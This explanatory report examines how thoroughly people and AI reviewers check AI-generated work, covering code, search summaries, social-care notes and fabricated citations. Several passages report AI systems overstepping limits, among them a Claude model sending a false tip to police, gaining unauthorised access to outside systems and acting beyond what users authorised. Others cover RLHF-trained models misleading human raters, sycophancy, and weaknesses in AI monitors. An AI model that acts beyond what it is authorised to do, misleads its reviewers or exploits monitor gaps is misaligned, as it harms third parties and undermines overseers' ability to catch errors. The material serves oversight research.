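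A script that somebody runs once and deletes can often go unread, and such scripts may account for much of the growth. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged at the time, and that the share came closer to 90% only if one also counted things like single-use scripts. But even if nine-tenths of the code in the example needed no review, reviewing the rest would still take an hour and a half a day, more than four times as long as in 2024.

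### How long unintended actions went unnoticed

AI companies' records of what their models do in tests can also go unread for months. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They hadn't noticed the tip either, because it had gone to spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in their records only after Anthropic called.

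Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this case and the others of the same kinds that the company had found had minimal real-world impact. The delay is still informative because it would have been just as long if the message had done more damage before anyone looked.

Anthropic took longer, about seven months, to find a more serious case. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Because there were so many transcripts, Anthropic left the search to AI agents, which found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts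 contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 77 people. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 40%, and people or earlier searches had already found all four.

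### When training rewards approval

These gaps matter for AI safety because developers rely on people to check the work of AI systems. If a model writes most of a company's code, it probably also writes some of the software that trains and tests later models. A mistake in that software could hide other mistakes. For example, a faulty safety test might pass every model, and a reviewer who approved the test without reading it would have no later sign that anything was wrong.

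More careful reading would help less if bad work looked good. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kinds they rate highly. This favours correct answers, but also wrong answers that the raters believe. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a reading question, or a program it wrote, was correct. After the training, models convinced people more often without being right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

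The models in that experiment were much weaker than current ones, and people with more time might have caught more errors, though many reviewers at work don't have ten minutes either. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too eager to agree with users. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Flattery is a different fault from a convincing error in a program, but both can arise when a rating measures what the rater likes.

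AI reviewers may be open to persuasion too. Anthropic's automated check for auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad command. It found that the check did worse on a set of risky actions when the check also received the explanations and the results of earlier commands. People who review a pull request generally see the agent's description of the change alongside the code, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research linking features of those descriptions to whether projects merge the changes.

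### Checking the AI reviewers

With so much to read, companies increasingly use AI systems to review the work of other AI systems. These reviewers don't get tired, but they make mistakes, so people need to measure how often. Anthropic tested an early version of its AI reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

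Anthropic's check could have missed fewer actions if it had interrupted users more often. It works in two stages. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless commands, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. With that many false alarms, users might well have switched the check off. Anthropic describes the finished check as an improvement for people who had been skipping prompts altogether, but arguably a step backwards for those who had been reading each one carefully.

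*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests on GitHub and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the gap to noisy comments from the AI tools. But maintainers may ignore pull requests they don't want, leaving the AI tool's comments as the only review. The low merge rate would then be weak evidence about the quality of those comments.

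When an AI reviews work, people still have to check the AI reviewer. In one respect this is easier than checking the original work, because researchers can give the reviewer thousands of planted errors and measure how many it catches, which they can't do with a busy engineer. But those tests contain only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and an AI reviewer from the same model family as the AI that wrote the work may overlook the same errors.

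Because errors are rare, a spot check of real work can find none even when many exist. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic. If staff had reread a random 1,000 of those it cleared and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that Claude had wrongly cleared no more than about 0.3% of the cleared transcripts. That would still allow for more than 27,000 missed cases.

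## What people say about their own reading and checking

Researchers can ask people in surveys and interviews whether they thought they had checked the AI's work, which records of clicks, edits and approvals don't show. The answers are less reliable than the records, but they cover work that leaves no trace, such as a social worker reading over a note before filing it.

### Reading and trusting search summaries

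*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Asked whether they "ever read" AI summaries "at the top of a search engine result", 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), the share saying yes was 72% among adults under 30, 68% among those aged 30 to 49, 59% among those aged 50 to 64, and 38% among those 65 and older.

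The 60% measures how many people have tried AI summaries, not how much they depend on them. Because the question includes the word "ever", someone who glanced at one summary last winter and someone who relies on ten a day would both answer yes. "Read" could mean finishing the summary or reading only its first line, and some of the people who weren't sure may not know which text on the page an AI system wrote.

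Answers about trust depend on the options people can choose from. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Among those who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, though only 6% trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) used a YouGov survey from June and July 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Among Americans who had seen an AI answer in the past week, 49% trusted such answers and 24% distrusted them. Simon and colleagues let people answer that they neither trusted nor distrusted the answers, but Pew's results have no neutral group, so many of Pew's 46% probably had no strong opinion.

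People rate chatbots lower than search summaries. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, a yearly international survey, a fifth of people said they trusted chatbots' answers, while 37% trusted the news in general, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. In the UK, only 6% trusted the chatbots. Among people who already use chatbots, 44% trusted news from them, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Using chatbots may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may avoid them.

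### How often people say they open the sources

Simon and colleagues asked people who had seen AI answers in search results how often they clicked through to the sources. Eight percent said always, 25% often, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Among those aged 18 to 24, 39% answered "always" or "often", compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

"Often" is hard to compare with a click rate because people may mean different things by it. "Always" has only one meaning, so it gives the fairest comparison. If 8% of people always click, and they see as many summaries as everyone else, at least 8% of summaries should lead to a click on a source. Pew's browsing records from March 2025 show such clicks in 1% of visits. The survey covers six countries and the records only one, and Pew's method missed some clicks, but it is still very unlikely that everyone who said "always" does always click.

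Simon and colleagues warn that self-reports may not match behaviour, but they consider their results broadly in line with the browsing records. They could be right if people were thinking of any page they opened after a search, including the ordinary results. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, 28% of searches with a summary led to an outside page, close to the 33% of people who said they always or often click. But the answers would then mean something different, because people often open an ordinary result just to continue their search.

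Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. Simon and colleagues suggest that people use the links to learn more rather than to check the answer, or that clicking builds trust when the source agrees with the summary. Studies that recorded behaviour found the opposite pattern. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots visited fewer websites, and Agarwal and Sen found that participants who trusted AI-generated information clicked slightly less. One explanation is that distrustful people skip the summary and its links and go straight to the ordinary results. Another is that people who are enthusiastic about a tool give favourable answers to every question about it, including how carefully they use it.

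Chatbot users in the 2026 survey say they click through to news sources fairly often. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, puts the share who always or often do so at 42%. The much-repeated figure of about 4% is a share of all respondents, and it is low mainly because only about 10% of them had used a chatbot for news in the past week (42% of 10% is about 4%). Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the report's co-authors, gives the 4% figure in Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). It covers 27 countries and territories, and compares with 19% who always or often click through from search engines and 17% from social media.

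In The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 44% of chatbot users who click through gave verifying facts as a reason, and 43% gave checking the source. Both shares are much higher than among people who click through from search engines or social media.

### Using AI for news despite its errors

Interviews help explain why people don't open the sources even when they expect mistakes in AI answers. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes two interview studies about AI and news, one of 20 people by researchers at Northwestern University and one of 53 people by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation. All 20 people in the Northwestern study preferred asking an AI system to going directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said participants knew the answers were imperfect but found the convenience worth it for most of what they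 did. People in both studies also disliked the advertisements and paywalls on publishers' sites.

The Northwestern participants used AI for a quick overview but still went to established outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories. Participants in the other study saw chatbots as a supplement to journalism. Under the cost-benefit formula, this is roughly the right approach, provided that people can tell in advance which stories matter.

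Participants in the Northwestern study judged answers by scanning the citations for names such as CNN or The New York Times, often without clicking, and took a familiar name as a reason to believe the text. One called this a "transitive property", meaning that if CNN is trustworthy, so is an answer that cites CNN. This reasoning works only if the answer reports CNN correctly, and a reader would need to open the cited story to check that. Chatbots have misattributed quotations and made up links in tests by the Tow Center, the journalism research centre at Columbia University that published the article.

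Interviews with 73 volunteers can't show how common these habits are. But these volunteers already knew that AI makes mistakes, so not having been told can't be the only reason people fail to check. A general warning under the answer would have told them nothing new.

### Social workers and AI-written notes

A social worker who files a faulty note puts a child or a vulnerable adult at risk, whereas a reader who skips a source mostly takes the risk themselves. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study of AI transcription tools in social care, which work much like the AI note-takers that doctors use. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the Institute's associate directors, reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

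The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Most social workers were enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved their time on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years.

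The local authorities expected social workers to check and correct every document. The social workers accepted this as part of their job but had no shared idea of what a check involved. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said that some social workers skimmed the document for about two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and then pasted it into the council's system. He said others went through it line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time, and Parker reports that some spent hours.

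At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a person can read about 475 words in two minutes, enough to read a short summary once. The transcript of an hour's conversation would take about 38 minutes to read, so a quick check can't cover what the person said. The social workers who reported the largest time savings may therefore include some who checked the least, and a council that measures only time saved would rate their results as the best. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that one social worker told the researchers that colleagues discussed how much time the tool saved more often than the quality of its notes. One manager wanted to find out whether staff could make two home visits a day instead of one.

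Social workers described errors ranging from trivial to dangerous. In the most serious case, an AI draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned. The social worker noticed and removed the statement. Others found "gibberish", misspelt names or the names of the wrong people. One draft focused on details such as the weather or pets when what mattered was that a child's parents were arguing intensely at home. Some social workers also objected to formal or dehumanising language about the people in their care, which one called "horrific".

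None of the social workers interviewed said that errors had got into their own records, and they were confident that they caught them. Several, however, had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records, including a child's file with wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat. A social worker who misses an error doesn't know it, so they will remember only the errors they caught, while a colleague who opens the file later can see the ones they missed. Both accounts could also be true if the more careful social workers were the ones who agreed to an interview.

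The study can't establish an error rate, and it doesn't compare the tool's notes with notes that social workers write themselves. Parker points out that a tool with some errors might still produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. She also warns that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder to spot than a false statement.

It was also unclear who would be responsible if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care. Social workers assumed full responsibility for the documents, and the Institute warned that they could face professional or legal consequences. Bruff asked whether the wider care system or the companies that make the underlying models should share the blame. Some councils banned the tools for statutory work, and some police forces banned them from joint meetings with social workers and children. By September 2026, the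 concern had spread to the courts. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools was affecting the integrity of written documents and posed "significant risks" for family justice.

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has tried to make checking compulsory. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work service, said in the same webinar that staff must edit every note and that managers provide further quality assurance, which includes making sure that records are personal to the family and don't look as if AI wrote them. But requiring an edit doesn't ensure that staff correct the errors, and a note can sound personal and still be false. The simulation by Biro and colleagues showed that physicians can edit a draft and leave the dangerous part in it.

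Public support for these tools seems to depend on whether someone checks the output. Jed Meers of the University of York asked carers in England to judge descriptions of a care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when the description mentioned no check. When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but below them for privacy. They knew only that the social worker had checked the summary, not how long the check took.

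People also doubt that such checks happen. In the survey by Simon and colleagues, 33% thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it (25% in the UK).

### Effort and "workslop" in offices

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 office workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported, for each one, whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took compared with working without AI. They usually reported less effort. Those more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from finding information to verifying it.

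The survey recorded people's impressions of their own thinking but didn't test it, so it can't show that AI makes people worse at thinking. It also can't show that confidence in the AI system caused people to think less. Easy tasks could explain both the confidence and the reduced thinking, because people have good reason to trust a tool with a routine email and little reason to think hard about it. Misplaced confidence is more worrying, but the survey can't identify who has it from their own impressions.

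*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues, defines "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The recipient may then have to do the thinking that the sender skipped. Of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

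The annual figure follows from the monthly one if about 41% of staff are affected (186 × 12 × 4,100 ≈ 9.1 million), but the underlying estimates are rough. Recipients said that about 15% of the content they received was workslop. At an assumed wage of $35 an hour, $186 pays for a little over five hours, or fewer than three instances a month. If those made up 15% of the content, recipients got only about 18 pieces a month, and most office workers receive far more. The calculation also leaves out any time the sender saved. And recipients had to guess whether AI had written a document, so some of what they reported may have been bad writing by people.

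The survey is evidence that people read at least some AI documents critically, because those who complain about workslop have read enough of it to notice that something is missing. Documents that nobody read closely would not appear in the survey.

### When AI reads what AI wrote

A recipient who suspects that a colleague generated a ten-page report in two minutes may not want to spend 20 minutes reading it, and can ask an AI system for a summary instead. There is little data on how often this happens, and the nearest figures are about news. Among the 731 people in the survey by Simon and colleagues who had used AI for news in the past week, 40% had asked it to summarise a story and 37% to find or evaluate a source. They were not asked whether AI had written the story, and people often wouldn't know.

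Suppose an AI-written report has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and an AI summary of it has a 22% chance of contradicting the report. The 22% is the rough estimate for ten-sentence news summaries from the audit by Xia and colleagues. If the two are independent, there is about a 30% chance of at least one of these problems (1 − 0.9 × 0.78). The summary would leave out some of the report's errors, but it could equally leave out the odd detail that would have made a careful reader suspicious. If the recipient reads only the summary and the sender hasn't read the report either, no person has read the full text, although both could honestly say they had gone through it with the help of AI.

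### Why people overstate their checking

Ross Arguedas says self-reports mislead because people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer that makes them look good. Both reasons apply strongly to checking. Opening a source takes a few seconds and is easy to forget, so people probably estimate their habits from the times they remember checking, such as when they looked up a drug interaction. They are less likely to remember the many searches in which they checked nothing. Few people want to tell a researcher or an employer that they approve documents without checking them.

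People can also overstate their checking without misremembering anything. A social worker who spends two minutes reading a note may sincerely call that a check, even though they compared it only with their memory. Researchers would get better answers by asking people whether they opened a source or a recording the last time they dealt with an AI summary or draft. They could then compare each answer with a log of the same occasion, instead of comparing one group's reported habits with another group's logged clicks.

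Surveys by companies that could profit from the results deserve less weight. A company that sells software for checking AI text benefits if its survey finds that staff rarely check such text or that errors are expensive. It can choose the questions, recruit people who already worry about the problem, and publish only the most striking answers. The workslop research has a milder conflict of interest, because several of its authors work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers.

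Figures also lose their context as other outlets repeat them. EMARKETER's *Most Consumers are Seeing AI Summaries in Search Results* (2025) cites a survey by Fractl, a marketing agency, in which 49% of US adults "still check traditional links" when using AI search tools. Without the wording of the question, that could mean that half of people check every time or that half have done it once. The same piece says a Pew "survey" found that 58% of adults had viewed a results page with an AI summary, but that figure came from browsing records. Readers can't tell from the piece that the Pew figure, unlike Fractl's, measures what people did rather than what they said they did.

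## Reported cases of AI documents that nobody checked

When a published document cites a book that doesn't exist, nobody checked that citation. Surveys are weaker evidence, because people can say they check sources when they don't. Cases of made-up citations also tend to leave letters, emails and court rulings in which the people responsible explain what they did and what they missed.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

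In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long, according to Fortune (2025).

In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its staff had used ChatGPT and its own AI platform, MyAssist, for two publishing tasks near the end of the project. Staff had the tools shorten a summary of a court case, and complete a source list and draft citations in the required style. Deloitte wrote that its staff had been trained to review AI output against the sources, and that its review had corrected some errors but missed others.

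DEWR then had a chance to find the errors itself. Emails that DEWR (2025) released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues" three days before the final report. Nine were broken links in footnotes, including footnotes 47 and 63, so the official had evidently tried many of the links. Footnote 48 had no link to try. In the published report, it cites a book on welfare law by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote.

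Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told news outlets that the report was "full of fabricated references". On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, the Australian Financial Review questioned DEWR and Deloitte. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation from a federal judge. Deloitte had misspelt the judge's name and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. It later rewrote its summary of the case, which was in the body of the report, so its first reply was wrong.

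DEWR also checked the citations itself and marked 46 of the 140 entries for the final report (33%) as needing review. Some had minor errors that people also make, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author. For about half of the 46, DEWR could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist. Two of the published web addresses ended in fragments such as "+2", which look like the source labels that ChatGPT adds to its answers.

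In September, DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, according to letters in the department's second release. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but it complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the citation errors. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In October, its Australian chief executive apologised in a letter and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Six weeks earlier, Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that a review took place, which could also be true if the review was nominal.

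Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood. They may well stand, because much of the work was software analysis, which didn't depend on the legal footnotes. A revised version came out on 3 October, but it needed correcting too, and the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another update on 3 February 2026.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

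In October 2025 KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked each of the report's 45 citations and judged only five accurate. Most of the others seemed to point to a real web page but had the wrong title, and often the wrong author or date. Twelve were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells software that detects AI text and made-up citations, so it benefits from finding them.

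The investigators also judged whether each source they could trace supported KPMG's claim. The table combines their two sets of verdicts.

| Verdict on the citation | Number | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to trace | 12 | – | – | – |

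Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinated. Someone who checked only whether the sources existed would therefore have missed many of the false claims. KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company was using AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. In the source KPMG cited for a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were people.

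GPTZero published its findings on 12 June 2026, about seven and a half months after KPMG's AI report came out. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini had cited it in their answers. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London then said that claims about them were untrue or misleading, and KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

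The evidence about what went wrong inside KPMG is weaker than for Deloitte. GPTZero suspects that nobody at the firm checked the citations, because the errors are typical of language models and run through nearly the whole list. But AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the AI system used and the extent of its role remain unconfirmed. KPMG had several chances to notice the errors, because it also issued local versions, nearly identical apart from the foreword and contact details, and staff in those countries could have questioned the claims about companies they knew.

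GPTZero has reported similar faults at other large firms. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), whose summary of the incident is labelled "AI generated", lists four PwC reports with fabricated citations.

### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court cases that involve hallucinated material. The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

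Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes, as exceptions, some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. Charlotin doesn't try to count all fake citations, and a filing that no judge commented on won't appear.

Most of these cases provide little evidence about professional review because they involve people representing themselves, who usually have no colleague to check their work. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October, when it had 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The British barrister Matthew Lee found a similar pattern in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &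 Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), where 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers, though Lee also includes suspected and disputed cases.

The number of cases per quarter may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models, but some of it may disappear as he finds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those added were from earlier quarters.

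### The order that a judge signed

In a Georgia murder case, invented case law ended up in the judge's ruling. Hannah Payne, serving life plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. According to the state supreme court's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request with a brief that cited non-existent cases and others that didn't support her argument.

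Leslie also drafted an order for the trial judge, Jewel Scott. American judges often ask one side for a draft, so a judge, like a doctor given an AI-drafted letter, may sign text they did not write. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Scott denied Payne's request in September 2025 by signing Leslie's draft. That order also cited cases that do not exist.

The problem first came up in March 2026, when the state supreme court heard Payne's appeal. Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the order she prepared. She answered, "No, your honor, I do not believe so", according to Law & Crime. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the justices had identified nine faulty citations. Leslie then found another 12 that they had missed, and she blamed the errors on her use of AI.

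The supreme court cancelled the order in May. It also suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The Initial Report (2026) adds that the trial court must issue a new ruling, which neither side may draft. The justices did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial. A month before the hearing, Peterson had said that invented citations do relatively little harm as long as judges read the cases lawyers cite, which Scott apparently had not done.

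Opposing lawyers can also miss such errors, even though they have a strong incentive to find them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal in California, a lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court discovered this and fined him $10,000. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs because the opposing lawyers had not reported or even noticed the fabrications (LawNext, 2025).

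### Invented references in scientific papers

The company GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS and found more than 100 hallucinated citations in about 50 of them, or roughly 1% (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Several reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it.

GPTZero's software looks for each cited work online and flags those it can't match. The company says the software catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It gives no figure for false alarms but says they are more common than misses, because the software flags any source it can't verify.

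Even a low rate of false alarms matters when invented citations are rare. Suppose 4,000 papers have 40 references each, and 100 of the 160,000 references are invented. The software would catch 99 of them. If it flagged 1% of the sound references, it would also produce about 1,600 false alarms, and only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. The reliability of the published count therefore depends on how well people checked each warning.

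A rate of 1% of papers is low, and on these assumptions only 0.06% of references were invented. An invented reference also doesn't make a paper's results wrong. Reviewers generally concentrate on the methods and results, and few would look up 40 references. If reviewers have AI systems write their reviews, an invented reference could pass from one model to another without anybody looking for the source.

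### What an invented citation proves

An invented source is much stronger evidence that a document went unchecked than a missing click or an unedited draft is, because nobody can have compared the text with a source that doesn't exist.

Deloitte's account complicates this slightly, because if staff gave the AI tools a correct source list, someone may have read the real sources before the tools garbled the references. That is plausible for an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, which exists under a different title. It is less plausible for a 2012 article on social security attributed to Carolyn Adams, which Deloitte replaced with a 2014 article by Adams about the office of Australia's information commissioner. Deloitte also replaced six citations to various pages of Crawford's non-existent book with citations to a single chapter of another book, without page numbers.

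An invented citation proves that nobody successfully looked up the source after the AI system wrote the reference. Somebody may have searched for it, found nothing and assumed it was behind a paywall. People may also have read the rest of the document carefully, as the DEWR official who noticed a missing page number probably did.

These cases also show that several layers of review can fail on the same document. If three reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, one error in eight would get past all three. Reviewers aren't independent, though, if each relies on the others, and a second review adds little if the reviewer takes the first signature as proof that someone has checked. Scott may have assumed that a prosecutor would cite real cases, and DEWR had paid Deloitte for expert work.

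But these cases are poor evidence that AI made review worse, because officials who didn't look up the sources in 2025 may not have done so in 2015 either. Dishonest or careless people could invent references before language models existed, and nobody has audited older consultancy reports as closely as DEWR audited Deloitte's. The large number of entirely fictitious sources is probably new, though, since a person who makes an honest mistake rarely invents a whole book.

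### How common the failure is

We can't work out a failure rate from the consultancy cases, because nobody has counted the sound AI-assisted reports that the same firms published. GPTZero used an automated search to find reports worth investigating and wrote about the bad ones. A third of the entries in Deloitte's final report needed review, but that figure covers only one report, which people already suspected.

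Charlotin's database is similarly limited, because a fake citation enters it only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. If each of these steps happened half the time, the true number of cases would be eight times the recorded number, or nearly 19,000. Nobody knows the actual proportions, but in July 2025 Charlotin suspected that there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found.

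The recorded cases are still few compared with the number of lawyers, many of whom now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 361 entries involving lawyers in 2026 come to about one for every 3,600. Even eight times as many cases would be only one for every 450. The comparison is rough, because many lawyers never file anything in court and one entry can involve several lawyers. But it supports the more recent view Charlotin gave Robert, that there aren't that many cases "all things considered".

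That is reassuring about fabricated citations, but less so about checking in general. A lawyer who never checks AI output won't appear in the database if the AI system cites only real cases. If the number of database entries has fallen recently mainly because models improved, lawyers could be checking less than before. A citation to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is also harder to detect than a fabricated one, because somebody has to read the case.

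### Whether outside checks are enough

On a more optimistic reading of these cases, the errors came out and the people responsible faced consequences. Deloitte returned part of its fee, KPMG withdrew its report, and Payne will get a new ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made fake citations notorious, opposing lawyers and the court questioned the citations. The lawyers who had filed them then produced copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Expert or hostile readers do catch some of what internal review misses.

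These outside checks came late, though. The false citations in Payne's case stood in a court order for about six months, and KPMG's claims had spread to other publications before anyone publicly challenged them. Outside checks also shift the work to people who didn't create the problem, such as Rudge, who did not work for Deloitte when he found its mistakes. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes New York judge Linda Kevins warning that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party.

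Penalties could make people check before they file. In Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers (20%) record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. A $3,000 penalty alone would make that hour worthwhile only if checking prevented a penalty more than 10% of the time. The damage to a lawyer's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent, although Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations, because they were right on the merits.

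All of these documents also had readers outside the organisation that wrote them, such as opposing lawyers for a court filing and welfare scholars for a government report on welfare. Nobody outside the company will read the supplier report that a manager approves for the board, so an invented source in it may never be discovered.

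## Legal duties to review and measures to make review work

The laws that require human review mostly cover decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone or pay them a benefit, and a few kinds of official document. So a manager who approves a supplier report without reading it usually breaks no law on AI.

### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duty of this kind on the companies that supply AI systems. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, they must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A system that ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk, while one that writes meeting minutes or search summaries generally doesn't, so most AI-written text falls outside the article. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

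- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

The EU AI Act names automation bias, and it is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences and notes that providers have to enable awareness of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A provider could therefore arguably meet this duty with a warning that does not increase the share of errors reviewers catch.

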